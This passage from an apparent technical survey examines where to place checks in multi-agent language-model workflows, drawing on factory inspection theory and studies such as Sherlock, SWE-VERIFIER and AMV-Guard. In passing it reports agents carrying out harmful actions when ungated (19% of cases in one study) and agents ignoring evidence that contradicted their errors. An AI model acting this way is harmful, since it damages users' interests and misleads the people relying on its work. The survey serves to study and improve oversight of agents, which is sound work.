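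A stronger judge would find more errors. Singh and Pawar tried four other models on the researcher's text, where errors are easiest to see, and detection rates ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5. All four did better on percentages than on dollar amounts, because a cost figure that is 15% too high still looks plausible for a large company. Singh and Pawar extrapolate that Qwen3.5 would find 60% to 65% of errors in the final report, but they did not measure this. They also give no false-reject rate for the judges, so a judge could score just as well while flagging many correct figures.

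Stronger agents might make errors even harder to see. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote answers with 15 that judged them. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their wrong answers easy to reject. Strong models carried an early mistake consistently through the rest of the answer, and the judges were more likely to accept the result.

### Three placements

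In the placement test, Singh and Pawar ran the chain without checks, with a check after the reviewer, and with a check at each of the three handoffs between agents. The check was a program that compared numbers with reference values and allowed a difference of up to 2%. At a handoff, it marked the wrong figures and instructed the next agent to use the corrected ones.

| | No check | Final check | Check at each handoff |
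|---|---|---|---|
| False figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no false figure left, of 140 | 26 | 28 | 96 |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The checks at the handoffs clearly worked. They made no model calls and added about 0.9 seconds to each run, so a designer who has the reference values has little reason to leave any out.

The paper's wider claim, "When you verify matters more than whether you verify", doesn't follow from this test. The final check ran after the last agent had finished, so it could record errors but not correct the report. Even if it had found every false figure, the survival rate would have stayed the same, and the difference between 60.7% and 58.4% is probably chance variation between runs. The handoff checks ran earlier and could also trigger repairs, so the test can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of repair.

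A fair comparison would need a fourth arrangement, in which the final check sends a rejected report back to the researcher, as it does in the twenty-step run. That arrangement would probably have removed many of the false figures, since the matching program in the detection test still found 67.1% of them in the finished report. But each rejection would mean redoing all four stages, whereas the check after the researcher stops the chain before any later stage uses the figures.

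Singh and Pawar estimate that the handoff checks lowered quality by 0.51 points, from 4.44 in the runs with a final check to 3.93. But the final check couldn't change the reports, so the 0.28-point gap between those runs and the runs with no check, which scored 4.16, must come from something else, most likely chance. Compared with the runs that had no check, the drop is 0.23 points.

The score also measured only internal consistency, so a fluent report built on a false figure could score higher than a correct report with a gap in it. Such gaps were common. In 87 of the 266 cases where a handoff check caught a false figure, the false figure disappeared but the correct one didn't replace it. A later section covers this repair problem.

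### Later checks that caught the same errors

The check after the researcher flagged 75.4% of the 346 false figures, the check after the analyst flagged 51.7%, and the check after the writer flagged 10.7%. Singh and Pawar subtract each rate from 100% to get the chance that an error escapes, and conclude that an error is almost impossible to recover once it is part of a narrative.

However, these rates are shares of all 346 figures, many of which were no longer in the text by the later checks. The table uses counts calculated from the paper's percentages and assumes that each flag concerned a figure still in the text.

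| Check after | Flagged | Still in the text | Flagged, as a share of those still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 261 | 335 | 78% |
| Analyst | 179 | 243 | 74% |
| Writer | 37 | 85 | 44% |

The share of remaining errors detected hardly fell between the researcher and the analyst. It fell at the writer's stage, but by much less than the drop from 75.4% to 10.7% suggests. The 85 figures left by then were also an unusual group, because they had already got through two checks.

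Singh and Pawar then multiply the three escape rates, 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, and predict that 10.6% of false figures would get through. They compare this with the 16.2% that survived to the final report. That is the wrong comparison, because checks had flagged some of those figures but no agent had corrected them. The share that escaped every check was 23.1%, more than twice the prediction.

Multiplying the rates assumes that the checks miss errors independently. But the check after the researcher missed 85 figures, and the two later checks together found only five of them. If the checks had been independent, the one after the analyst would have found about 44 by itself. The first check had already caught nearly everything the later ones caught.

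The overlap is unsurprising, since all three checks used the same program, reference values and tolerance. Singh and Pawar attribute many of the misses to changes of format, rounding and units. A program that fails to match "71200" with "$71.2B" once is likely to fail again. In the twenty-step run discussed earlier, a small blind spot limited the benefit of repeated checks, and here the blind spot covered almost a quarter of the errors.

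The later checks may still have been useful. Of the 261 figures that the check after the researcher flagged, at least 158 were still in the analyst's text. The number of false figures fell sharply only at the next stage, from 243 to 85, after the check on the analyst's text had flagged many of them again. Perhaps the writer needed the second warning, or perhaps the first one took effect late. Singh and Pawar advise designers to prioritize the first check and rate it above the other two combined, but they didn't include a run with only the first check, which would be needed to test this.

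Checks by language models are likely to overlap as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, more so when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on judging the same set of wrong answers to questions about medical images, each in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them. Models were more likely to accept a wrong answer when they had written it themselves, even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how deceptive each model's errors were.

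A model can catch some of its own errors on a second look. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied models that gave a wrong answer and then defended it with false claims. Asked about those claims separately, GPT-3.5 identified 67% of them as false, GPT-4 87% and Llama 2 94%. But a second check adds most when it is a different kind of check from the first, as with the judge and the matching program that checked the researcher's text.

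### Where a single check belongs when detection falls

Despite these problems, the experiment gives good reason to think that the chance of detecting an error can depend on how long ago it was made and what has happened to it since. Standard inspection models leave this out. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* does not account for the age of a defect, even though its inspectors are erratic. The closest thing in the older work is Trippi's rule about inspecting an assembly before it gets its outer casing.

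An invented example shows how a falling detection rate affects where to place a check. A process has three stages and room for one check. In 100 runs, stage 1 causes an error in 10, stage 2 in 5 others and stage 3 in 3 others. The check catches 80% of errors made in the stage just before it. In the first case, it catches older errors at the same rate. In the other two cases, its detection rate falls with each stage that has passed since the error. The table gives the number of errors caught.

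| Check after | 80% at any age | 80%, 50%, 20% | 80%, 30%, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | **8.0** |
| Stage 2 | 12.0 | **9.0** | 7.0 |
| Stage 3 | **14.4** | 6.9 | 4.9 |

If an error's age doesn't affect detection, the best place for the check is at the end, where it can catch errors from all three stages. As detection falls faster with age, the best place moves earlier, to stage 2 and then to stage 1.

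This happens only because most errors arise early. If each stage caused an error in 6 runs, the check after stage 3 would catch the most errors in all three cases. It would have the same 80% chance of catching the newest errors as any earlier check, and some chance of catching older ones. Tests of the Sherlock system, covered in a later section, also favoured checks on the last steps.

Singh and Pawar introduced all the errors at the first stage, so an early check was bound to look best. Their detection rates fall too slowly to support the same conclusion when errors arise at every stage. Suppose a judge catches 72.0% of errors at the stage where they arise, 60.4% one stage later and 53.2% two stages later. In a three-stage process, a check after stage 1 would catch more errors than a check after stage 3 only if stage 1 caused over seven times as many errors as each later stage, or almost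 four fifths of all errors.

Checking early also reduces the work agents have to redo. Suppose detection rates follow the fastest decline, 80%, 30% and 10%, and each stage introduces an error in 6 runs. A check after stage 3 catches 7.2 errors, and the agents redo three stages for each. A check after stage 2 catches 6.6 errors, and they redo two stages for each. The later check catches 0.6 more errors but requires 8.4 more stages of work, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong result is worse than 14 extra stages. This calculation leaves out false alarms and new errors in the redone work.

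### Whether natural errors behave the same way

The errors in the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined arose naturally rather than being planted. They tended to come early, which supports an early check but doesn't establish that four fifths arose in the first third. Unlike in the financial chain, the evidence of the error was mostly still available, and a late check that read the whole record could have used it. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31% of the runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response ever removed the error.

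Errors can shrink as agents pass work along. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. In the three-agent chains, the score for unsupported claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.42 after the first agent to 0.27 after the last. Between one agent and the next, 54.6% of the false claims they tracked became weaker or disappeared through correction, and 7.3% became worse. The agents also deleted or wrongly "corrected" some claims, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. The unsupported-claims score depends partly on how similar a claim's wording is to a reference fact, so it is a looser measure than a count of false figures.

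Two differences probably explain why these errors shrank and those in the financial chain didn't. Each agent in the study by Jamshidi and colleagues saw the original question and everything the earlier agents had written. The topics were also general knowledge, so a model could correct a false claim about photosynthesis from memory, which it can't do for one company's cost of goods sold.

This suggests that a check should come before later agents lose access to the source. *Maat* (2026) likewise places checks at the handoffs between agents, because later agents treat whatever they receive as authoritative. For instance, an invented discount leads to a wrong invoice. These checks have to test the content as well as the format, since an invoice can have every field in the right format and still break a pricing rule.

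Singh and Pawar also mention, but didn't test, passing figures between agents as labelled data with their sources instead of as prose. If each figure kept its reference to the filing, checking it against the filing might be almost as easy after the reviewer as after the researcher.

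## Workflows that branch and merge: assembly plants and the Sherlock system

The four agents that wrote the financial report worked in a single chain, like the production lines in earlier sections. Many factories instead make parts on separate lines and join them at the end, and many agent systems split a task between several agents and then combine their results. One bad part or result can then spoil the good ones it is combined with.

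### Screening plans for networks

Britney (1972), in *Optimal Screening Plans for Nonserial Production Systems*, extended the inspection problem to production networks of any shape. A plan sets the share of items that inspectors test at each possible station, and its cost includes inspection, repair and the defects that get through. Because defective items may reach a station from several lines, Britney traced them with an absorbing Markov chain, which gives the probability that an item moves from one state to another until it reaches a state it never leaves, such as "shipped". A planner can use these probabilities to calculate how much defective material takes each path.

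The all-or-nothing result for production lines also holds for workflows that branch and merge. Britney showed that if the cost is quasi-concave, meaning that a mixture of two plans never costs less than the cheaper one, the best plan tests either all of the items or none at every station. When inspectors make mistakes, the result can fail if the factory has too few of them to follow the plan it would otherwise choose.

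The shortest-route calculation is harder to apply to a network. On a single line with perfect inspectors, the cost of everything after a station depends only on the station's position, but in a network it also depends on what the factory did on the other branches. Suppose a product has two parts, each faulty 20% of the time. A product with a faulty part costs the factory 100, and testing a part and making any needed repair costs 17.

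- Without tests, 36% of products are faulty, at a cost of 36 per product.
- Testing one part costs 17 and leaves 20% of products faulty, for a total of 37.
- Testing both parts costs 34 and leaves no faulty products.

The two tests are worthwhile only when used together. A planner who started with no tests and considered one station at a time would add neither and miss the best plan. Britney therefore treated every station as a yes-or-no choice and searched the combinations by branch and bound. This method builds a plan one choice at a time. When no way of completing a partial plan could beat the best full plan found so far, it drops the partial plan, goes back a step and tries another choice.

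Later work on assembly looked at smaller cases. Zheng (2000) studied products with two components, made in batches whose share of defective units is random. The factory weighs the cost of inspecting and repairing components before assembly against the cost of warranty claims. Because the defect rate is uncertain, the argument for testing all or none does not directly apply. Altham (2012), in *Inspection for faulty components before or after assembly of manufactured items*, describes a garment-manufacturing problem supplied by the retailer Marks and Spencer. Each garment has a fixed number of components, and each component has a small chance of being faulty. The factory can inspect the components before sewing them together or inspect the finished garment.

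### A merge of three branches

The twenty-step run can be rearranged like a small assembly plant. Suppose three agents each do five steps in parallel, and a joining stage of five steps then combines their results. The per-step error rate is still 3%, a perfect check still costs 1, and the result is wrong if any of the twenty steps goes wrong.

Each part is wrong with probability p = 14.1%. If the joining stage needs m parts, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is

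1 − (1 − p)^m.

The table compares a single check at the end, where a rejection sends everything back, with a check on every part plus one at the end.

| Parts | At least one part is wrong | Expected work, check at the end only | Expected work, parts checked too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1% | 14.9 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 26.3% | 25.3 | 21.0 |
| 3 | 36.7% | 38.6 | 27.9 |
| 5 | 53.3% | 77.3 | 41.9 |
| 10 | 78.2% | 299.1 | 76.9 |

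Checking each part separately hardly matters when there is only one, but when there are ten, having the agent check only the finished product takes nearly four times as much work as checking each part, because any bad part means redoing the other nine as well.

The first few checks save the most work. In the three-part case, checking one part lowers the expected work by 6.4 steps, checking a second by another 3.4, and checking the third by only 0.9. Checking the parts also saves work only if errors are common enough. If the per-step error rate were below about 0.9%, checking none of the three parts would take less work than checking all of them.

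The expected work for three parts is the same as for the original run with a check after every fifth step, but branching shortens the elapsed time. If a check takes as long as a step, the original run takes the time of 27.9 steps on average. The branched run takes 15.6 with each part checked and 20.2 with a check only at the end.

A merge also allows a check of all the parts together just before the joining stage. If the check gives only one verdict, the agents redo all three parts after a rejection, and the total is 32.3 steps of work. If it can identify the bad parts, still using 1 step of work, the agents redo only those parts and the total falls to 25.9, less than with separate checks. One step is probably too little for a model that has to read three reports, but realistic for a program that compares a few numbers.

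Fallible checks on each part give less protection when several parts are merged. As calculated earlier, a five-step part that has passed the fallible check is still wrong 3.3% of the time. With three such parts, the chance that at least one is wrong is 9.7%, and with ten it is 29%. A workflow that merges many parts therefore needs more accurate checks on each part or another check on the combined material.

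Some errors show up only in the finished product. Two agents may each write half of a program, and each half may pass its own tests even though the two use different date formats. Checking the parts can't replace checking the whole for errors like this. Other errors, like those in the financial report's figures, are easy to see in a part but hard to see after the parts are combined.

The formula assumes that the product needs every part. If three agents answer the same question and the joining stage takes a majority vote, as in the Towers of Hanoi system, one wrong answer doesn't change the result, and adding branches makes it more reliable. How much a merge increases the risk therefore depends on whether it needs every input or chooses among answers to the same question.

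### Planting faults in a workflow

In an agent workflow, it is hard to know how much an error at one step will damage the final answer, because later steps may correct it, ignore it or build on it. In November 2025, researchers at Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin presented Sherlock, a system that estimates this damage by deliberately inserting errors. A language model first breaks a task into a graph of smaller steps, some in sequence and some in parallel, and Sherlock decides which of them to check.

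To measure a step's sensitivity, Ro and colleagues ran the workflow normally and recorded the answer. They then planted a fault at that step, reran everything after it, and measured how much less accurate the final answer was. The step's score is the average loss of accuracy over all the planted faults. They turned off random sampling so that it wouldn't affect the comparison.

They planted three kinds of fault, in proportions taken from an earlier study of failures in multi-agent systems:

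| Fault | What the researchers changed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent departs from its instructions | Replaced the step's instructions | 28.63% |
| The agent loses information | Removed some or all of the text from earlier steps | 18.68% |
| The agent does the work wrongly | Replaced the step's output | 52.69% |

They left out failures of control, such as repeating a step or stopping at the wrong time, and rescaled the other shares to add up to 100%. This matters for long runs. The chat agent that spent 81 turns waiting for a reply, for example, had this kind of failure.

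The tests covered more than 100 workflow graphs and 15,000 runs on problems in reasoning, mathematics and programming. Faults in the last step did the most harm, and faults in the first step came second. Faults in the middle did the least, because later steps could often correct them. Misreading the task at the start was harder to correct, because every later step then worked on the wrong problem.

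Steps with many inputs were more sensitive than steps with few. The number of later steps that used a step's output made little or no difference. If all the branches eventually meet in one answer, an error makes that answer wrong whether it reaches one other step or five. The number of outputs would still affect how much work the agents have to redo, but Ro and colleagues did not include rework in the score. In the three-branch example, a bad plan at the start would spoil fifteen steps of work on the branches, while an error in one branch would spoil only that branch and the joining stage.

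### Where Sherlock places checks, and which ones

Based on these results, Sherlock assigns checks to the last step, then the first step, and then the steps in between, starting with those that have the most inputs. It stops when the budget for checks runs out. This order depends only on the shape of the graph, so the method also works for a workflow that a model has just generated. In the three-branch example, the first check would go to the joining stage, which comes last and has the most inputs.

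Sherlock also chooses a type of check for each step. Its checkers usually produce a new version of the work instead of just accepting or rejecting it. The same model may criticise and revise its own answer, or a larger model may supply the criticism. Other checkers sample several answers and look for a majority, ask a judge to compare answers from different models, or have the models debate.

More expensive checkers weren't always better, and some made the work worse. On tasks that require using tools, the working model was right 65.8% of the time without a check. Accuracy rose to 71.4% when a judge model read several sampled answers and picked the one closest to the majority, but fell to 39.7% when the same judge wrote a new answer based on the samples. Ro and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's training as a judge, which made it more likely to ignore format instructions. Those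 instructions matter a great deal when the output is a command to a tool.

They therefore trained a small model to choose a checker from the text of the task. For each training task they had measured every checker's cost and its gain in accuracy, and they scored each checker as

gain in accuracy − λ × cost,

where λ sets how much the user cares about cost. This plays the same role as the loss L in the twenty-step run, since a user who would suffer more from wrong work should accept a more expensive check.

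### Working ahead while a check runs

A slow check holds up everything after it, even though most work passes. In many of the tests by Ro and colleagues, checkers left 60% to 80% or more of outputs unchanged. Sherlock therefore starts the next steps while the check is still running. If the checker confirms the output, the agents have lost no time. If it changes the output, Sherlock discards the work that depended on the old version and reruns it from the corrected one.

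Sherlock limits how far the agents can run ahead of a check by starting only steps that should finish before the check does. Users can also set a budget for the extra computing. The expected waste is the chance that the check changes the output, multiplied by the computing used by the steps already started and their checks.

In the original twenty-step run with a perfect check after every fifth step, working ahead shortens the run from 27.9 to 24.9 steps of time. It adds only half a step of work, because a rejected segment means discarding one extra step. Slower checks increase the saving. If a check took as long as five steps, the run would take 46.6 steps of time with waiting and 31.6 with working ahead.

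If a checker only rewords an output, no rollback is needed. To detect this, Sherlock measures the word overlap between the old and new versions, which takes under 0.05 seconds, compared with two to three seconds for a call to a language model. For instructions and tool use, the measure was fairly good at identifying answers that meant the same. For code and mathematics it was no better than chance, since changing one character can change the result. Sherlock therefore always rolls back when the checker changes an output in those tasks.

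A harness should still wait for the check before any step that it can't undo, such as sending an email.

### Results against each baseline

The three main results of Sherlock each use a different baseline:

- Average accuracy rose by 18.3% compared with the same workflows without checks.
- The time needed to get a fully checked answer fell by up to 48.7% compared with Sherlock without working ahead. This figure is the average for programming tasks. The average saving was 30.6% for mathematics and 21.9% for reasoning tasks.
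- Checks cost 26.0% less than in AFlow, a system that searches for a good workflow by repeatedly trying out additional steps, such as debates.

Only one test isolates the effect of placement. Ro and colleagues compared their rule with random placement and even spacing, using the same checkers and budget. Their rule consistently gave higher accuracy for less money. But these are weak baselines, because random placement will often miss the last step, where an uncorrected error ends up in the answer. The test did not include the obvious alternative of spending the whole budget on the last step, so it can't show whether the checks on earlier steps were the best use of the remaining budget.

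Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did most of the work. Before any checks, it solved only 60.8% of the problems on one standard programming test. A stronger model would make fewer errors, so checks would probably improve its accuracy less.

### Harm is only half of the loss

Planting a fault shows how much harm it does, but not how often agents make such an error at that step. The expected loss from a step is the product of the two. An invented workflow with three steps shows how much this can matter:

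| Step | Chance of an error | Chance that the error spoils the answer | Expected loss, per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the work | 10% | 60% | 6.0 answers |
| Search for sources | 20% | 40% | 8.0 answers |
| Write the answer | 3% | 95% | 2.9 answers |

The harm from faults in these steps follows the order that Ro and colleagues found, so applying their rule would mean checking the writing first, the plan second and the search last. If checks are equally good at every step, ranking the steps by expected loss gives the opposite order. The fault proportions in Sherlock don't solve this problem, because they describe how common each kind of fault is across whole systems, and the tests applied the same mix to every step. A step that searches the web probably fails more often, and in different ways, than one that adds up a column of figures.

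Replacing the last step's output also nearly always changes the answer, because that output is the answer. More than half of the planted faults were replaced outputs, so the last step was almost certain to rank as the most sensitive. The result is still true, because no later step can repair an error there, but it was predictable without 15,000 runs. The more informative findings are that first steps are more sensitive than middle ones and that the number of inputs matters.

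In the three-branch example, more inputs raise the risk because each may already be wrong. Ro and colleagues instead planted faults in the step that combines the inputs, so their test shows that a mistake in combining does more harm when there are more inputs. The two effects are separate and probably reinforce each other. Last steps also tend to have the most inputs, so part of the pattern may reflect a step's position.

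A check on the last step, where the branches join, mainly finds errors made in the joining itself, unless the checker can also look at the original sources. If that step receives a wrong figure, five samples of its output may all repeat the mistake.

Judging by the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, real errors appear to arise early more often than Sherlock's ordering suggests. Neither Sherlock's tests nor the financial report experiment measured where natural errors arise, because the researchers planted the errors in both. A designer with records of past runs could estimate how often errors arise at each step and multiply that by the step's Sherlock score, which would rank the steps better than either number alone.

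### Correctors in a group of agents

Some groups of agents have no first or last step. They discuss a question over several rounds, reading one another's answers and revising their own. A wrong claim can circulate among them, and choosing where to check means choosing which agents to correct.

*How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (Itkin, July 2026) models such a group as a network in which each agent believes either a true claim or a false one. A few agents always believe the false claim, and a few correctors always believe the true one. In each round, each of the others usually adopts the majority view of its neighbours and otherwise picks at random. If every agent reads every other, the true claim prevails, apart from random variation, once correctors outnumber the agents that always believe the false one.

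When some agents have more connections than others, the outcome depends on which side has more connections in total. Suppose six false agents have four connections each, or 24 in all. It would take seven correctors with four connections each to outweigh them, but only two with sixteen each. In this model, it is therefore best to place correctors on the most connected agents.

Itkin tested this on 25 copies of a small language model, six of which held the false view. The agents had no question to reason about and only voted. Placing about 1.7 correctors at the best-connected agents gave the truth an even chance of winning, compared with about 7 in random positions. Itkin then replaced the ideal correctors with a somewhat larger model that read the evidence and was right 89.3% of the time. An even chance now required 3.8 correctors in the best positions or 10 in random ones.

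The advantage depends on agents copying one another. As Itkin gave the ordinary agents more evidence of their own, the difference between good and random positions shrank, and with full evidence it disappeared. In most real tasks, agents have some evidence, such as files or search results, so the advantage is likely to be smaller than in the pure voting test.

Correctors can also be wrong. In the model, a corrector that is right with probability q has a weight of 2q − 1, so one that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 0.8 and one that guesses has a weight of 0. If the only corrector is on a dominant agent, its mistakes also spread to every agent that copies that agent. In the example with two correctors, the false side would win whenever either corrector was wrong. Placing several reasonably good correctors on well-connected agents is safer than relying on one.

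Itkin also compared correcting a group early and late. In a sparse network where each agent has five neighbours and 10% of the agents always hold the false claim, slightly more than 10% of agents have to be correctors if the others start evenly divided. If all the others already believe the false claim, the share rises to about 32%. This is a reason to correct early even where there is no sequence of steps.

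The best positions change with the assumptions. If beliefs are numbers and agents move towards the average of their neighbours, the most useful position depends on the whole network and on where the other correctors are. In one example from Itkin's earlier paper, three tightly connected groups of five agents formed a chain. Placing eight correctors on the most connected agents reduced the model's error measure from 9.1 to 2.9. Random placement reduced it to 2.5, and choosing each position for the benefit it added reduced it to 2.3. The most connected agents were probably too close together, so their corrections overlapped.

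### Corrections that arrive late

Checks take time, and during a discussion the agents may have changed their views before the correction arrives. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a June paper with a revision in September, examined when such delays make a group less stable. In the simplest case, where the agents' influence on one another is negligible, the error of the group follows

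next error = current error − β × (error δ rounds ago).

β is the strength of the correction and δ is its delay. With a delay of two rounds and β = 0.3, an error that has stood at 10 for several rounds falls to 7, 4 and 1, overshoots to about −2.6 and then shrinks toward zero. With β = 0.8, it falls to 2, then −6, −14 and −15.6, and swings back to more than 21. The agents keep correcting an error they have already fixed, and each swing is larger than the last.

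The swings die away only if β is less than 2 sin(π / (4δ + 2)). A slower check requires a weaker correction, because this limit falls from 1 for a delay of one round to 0.62 for two rounds and 0.28 for five.

The result relies on three strong assumptions: beliefs are numbers that can lie on either side of the truth, corrections always point in the right direction, and agents influence each other equally. Overshooting is impossible when a claim is simply true or false. Growing swings in this equation also don't prove that real agents would swing forever.

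Itkin's experiments support only part of the model. In one, agents estimated numbers, and a program calculated how far they should move based on either their current answer or their answer from five rounds earlier. Five of six models showed clearly larger swings when the program used the older answer. But the program imposed the correction rule and the agents were prompted to follow it, so the experiment shows that agents can pass on a delayed signal but doesn't show that ordinary fact-checking behaves this way.

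The other experiment used 400 factual questions and a language model as the verifier, with feedback given either immediately or after five rounds. The results didn't show whether the delay made the share of wrong answers fluctuate more or less, mainly because the agents often declined to answer. Itkin concludes that neither experiment establishes how stable real factual debates are.

In a discussion, a late correction may concern a claim that the agents have already dropped, because they keep their newer views. Sherlock avoids this problem by also discarding the work that followed the error when a late check rejects an output. The agents then resume from the corrected output, so the correction applies to the version that the checker read.

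## Checking only some steps of a coding agent

A check that comes before a step takes effect leaves no work to discard, unlike Sherlock's late checks. *SWE-VERIFIER* tests such checks on agents that repair software, and compares checking every step with checking a few.

### Scoring an action before it runs

The coding agent proposes its next action, such as a command or an edit to a file. A small second model, the verifier, reads the task, the run so far and the proposed action, and scores the action from 0 to 1. If the score meets a threshold, the harness carries out the action. Otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives, the verifier scores them, and the harness carries out the one with the highest score.

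Most of the checks in earlier sections examine finished work. This one predicts whether an action will turn out well before the agent takes it, so a bad score leads to a few more proposals instead of a rollback. But the verifier has less evidence, because it can't see the error message the action would have produced. It also judges only one action at a time, so if it scores every fifth action in the twenty-step run, it never examines the other four. A check of finished work after every fifth step would cover all five steps since the last check.

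### The case against checking every step

In a pilot, an agent built on the model MiniMax-M2.7 attempted 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from software projects. Without a verifier, it solved 75.5% of them in 46.4 steps on average. When MiniMax-M2.7 itself compared five candidate actions at every step and chose one, the share solved rose only to 76.0%, with an average of 35.9 steps and 2.32 times the cost. With three candidates, the agent solved 76.2% in 38.2 steps at 2.16 times the cost.

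The runs became shorter, but every step included extra proposals and another call that read the history. The researchers calculate that checking every step this way would pay for itself at typical prices only if it shortened runs by about two thirds.

They then had another model label each step by phase, and compared five candidates only in certain phases or at fixed intervals.

| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost |
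|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| Fixing it | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| Closing out | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Closing out means that the agent declares the work finished. Checking only the closing-out steps gave the best result for the least extra cost, not counting the cost of labelling the phases. However, each row with checks comes from a single attempt at the 500 tasks, and one percentage point is five tasks. The baseline varied by about 1.4 points between runs, so the differences in tasks solved could be chance, though the differences in cost are too large for that.

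Closing-out steps may matter because a mistake in them can ruin a working fix. In four attempts at a bug in astropy, a library for astronomers, the agent found essentially the same fix and saw it work. In two of them, it then tidied up, left out a file that the fix needed, and submitted a patch that failed, with no later step in which to repair it.

### Training the gate

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run cheaply, to be both gate and selector. They started from 500 successful runs by two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. At each step they collected five possible actions from weak and strong models, dropped near-duplicates, and ran the rest. GPT-5.6 then scored the actions based on their results, which produced 30,000 scored actions from 6,000 steps. The small model learned to predict the scores without access to the results.

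The best version writes a checklist for the proposed action, then scores the action against it. The table compares this version with the same model before training.

| Method | MiniMax-M2.7: solved | Steps checked | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: solved | Steps checked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.5% | 0% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Untrained, every step | 76.4% | 100% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 100% | 2.03 |
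| Untrained, with gate | 76.9% | 12.6% | 1.20 | 73.6% | 8.0% | 1.17 |
| Trained, with gate | 77.2% | 3.4% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 3.6% | 1.13 |

A rate of 3.4% is about 1.6 checks per run. All four versions of the gate the researchers tried improved both agents, so the effect is probably real, but it is only eight or nine tasks in 500. For MiniMax-M2.7, the researchers chose the threshold using 202 of the same 500 tasks, which may overstate the improvement. The DeepSeek result is more convincing because the researchers used a threshold of 0.2 without tuning it for that agent.

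The cost figures also leave out the small model, which reads the run and scores an action at every step. If scoring an action cost 5% as much as taking a step, the cost for MiniMax-M2.7 would rise from 1.09 to about 1.14.

Comparing candidates more often could make the agent worse. On those 202 tasks, which the researchers picked because their results varied a lot, the agent solved 68.5% without a verifier. A trained verifier that gives only a score raised this to 72.3% when it compared candidates at 0.47% of steps, but lowered it to 67.2% when it compared them at every step. Each comparison can replace a good action with a worse one. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned from clearly different actions, whereas the candidates in a real run come from one agent and may differ only slightly.

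A good step is also harder to define than a good result. In one example, an agent had to fix a function that mistook one kind of web address for another, and three versions of a strong verifier each preferred a different next action. The version with a checklist gave 0.84 to a script that reproduced the bug, and the researchers agreed with it. The other two gave the script 0.21 and 0.22 because the agent had already reproduced the bug. This objection was reasonable, since the agent had tested the same two addresses a few steps earlier. But the script was still the safer choice because the two edits they preferred would each have broken something else.

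### When a check is worth buying

The gate resembles the policy of Eppen and Hurst, in which a factory inspects an item only when the probability that it is defective lies in a certain range. A low score means the action is probably bad, and the harness then runs a comparison. But the score isn't a probability, so the researchers had to find the threshold by trial.

In the twenty-step run, suppose a score that takes no extra work flags 80% of the wrong steps and 5% of the correct ones. The agent checks only the flagged steps, about 7% of the total, with a perfect check that takes as much work as one step. A flagged step is wrong 33% of the time and an unflagged one 0.6% of the time. With this gate, the run takes about 22 steps of work, compared with 27.9 for perfect checks after every fifth step. But the wrong steps that the score misses are never checked, which leaves an 11.6% chance that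 the delivered work is wrong. The gate is better only if delivering wrong work is less bad than doing about 50 extra steps.

The range in which a check is worthwhile also has an upper limit. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that is about to ship something to an address it stored sixty days ago. It can ship, check the address first, or decline. The address is equally reliable whether the parcel contains printed documents or something valuable, but the right decision may differ.

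Their model gives exact limits on when to check. Suppose the address is wrong with probability 10%, declining is as bad as 10 extra steps of work, and a check takes 1 step and gives the right answer 90% of the time. If the loss from shipping to a wrong address is less than about 31 steps, the agent should ship without checking. If the loss is between 31 and about 720 steps, it should check first. Above 720, it should decline without checking, because the address would still be wrong 1.2% of the time after a check had confirmed it. If the loss is instead fixed at 100 steps, a check is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong address is between about 2% and 44%. The coding agent's gate has no upper limit, because its only response to a low score is to generate alternatives.

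Wang, Wang and colleagues built a policy, AMV-Guard, that estimates these quantities before each action that changes something. It runs a check only if the result could change the decision. When they varied only the size of the loss, it checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium ones and 62.8% of high ones.

In ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where some of the facts the agent remembered had been secretly changed, the policy spent 33.9% less on checks than a static policy with the same information. Neither policy approved a harmful action. A simpler version worked less well in a second environment, AppWorld, where it spent 21.3% less on checks than the static policy but completed 28.0% of tasks, compared with 30.5% for the static policy. An agent without any gate completed 35.5% but carried out harmful actions in 19% of cases, compared with 8% for AMV-Guard.

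### When the agent knows about the verifier

In the coding experiments so far, the agent didn't know that a verifier might compare its actions. *SWE-VERIFIER* also reports an experiment in which MiniMax-M2.7 had the verifier as a tool. The agent was told that the verifier would choose among its proposals and was asked to vary them. It used the tool at 99% of steps but solved only 70.2% of tasks with three candidates and 69.2% with five, compared with 75.5% without a verifier.

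The runs were shorter, but the agent seems to have worked differently. The researchers compared the phases of each run with those of ordinary runs. Agreement fell to between 83% and 86% in the stretch where the agent normally moves from exploring the code to fixing it. When the agent didn't know about the verifier, agreement stayed above 93% throughout. The agent that knew about the verifier was also asked for varied proposals, so the harm may have come from that request and not from knowing about the verifier.

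### Agents that choose their own checks

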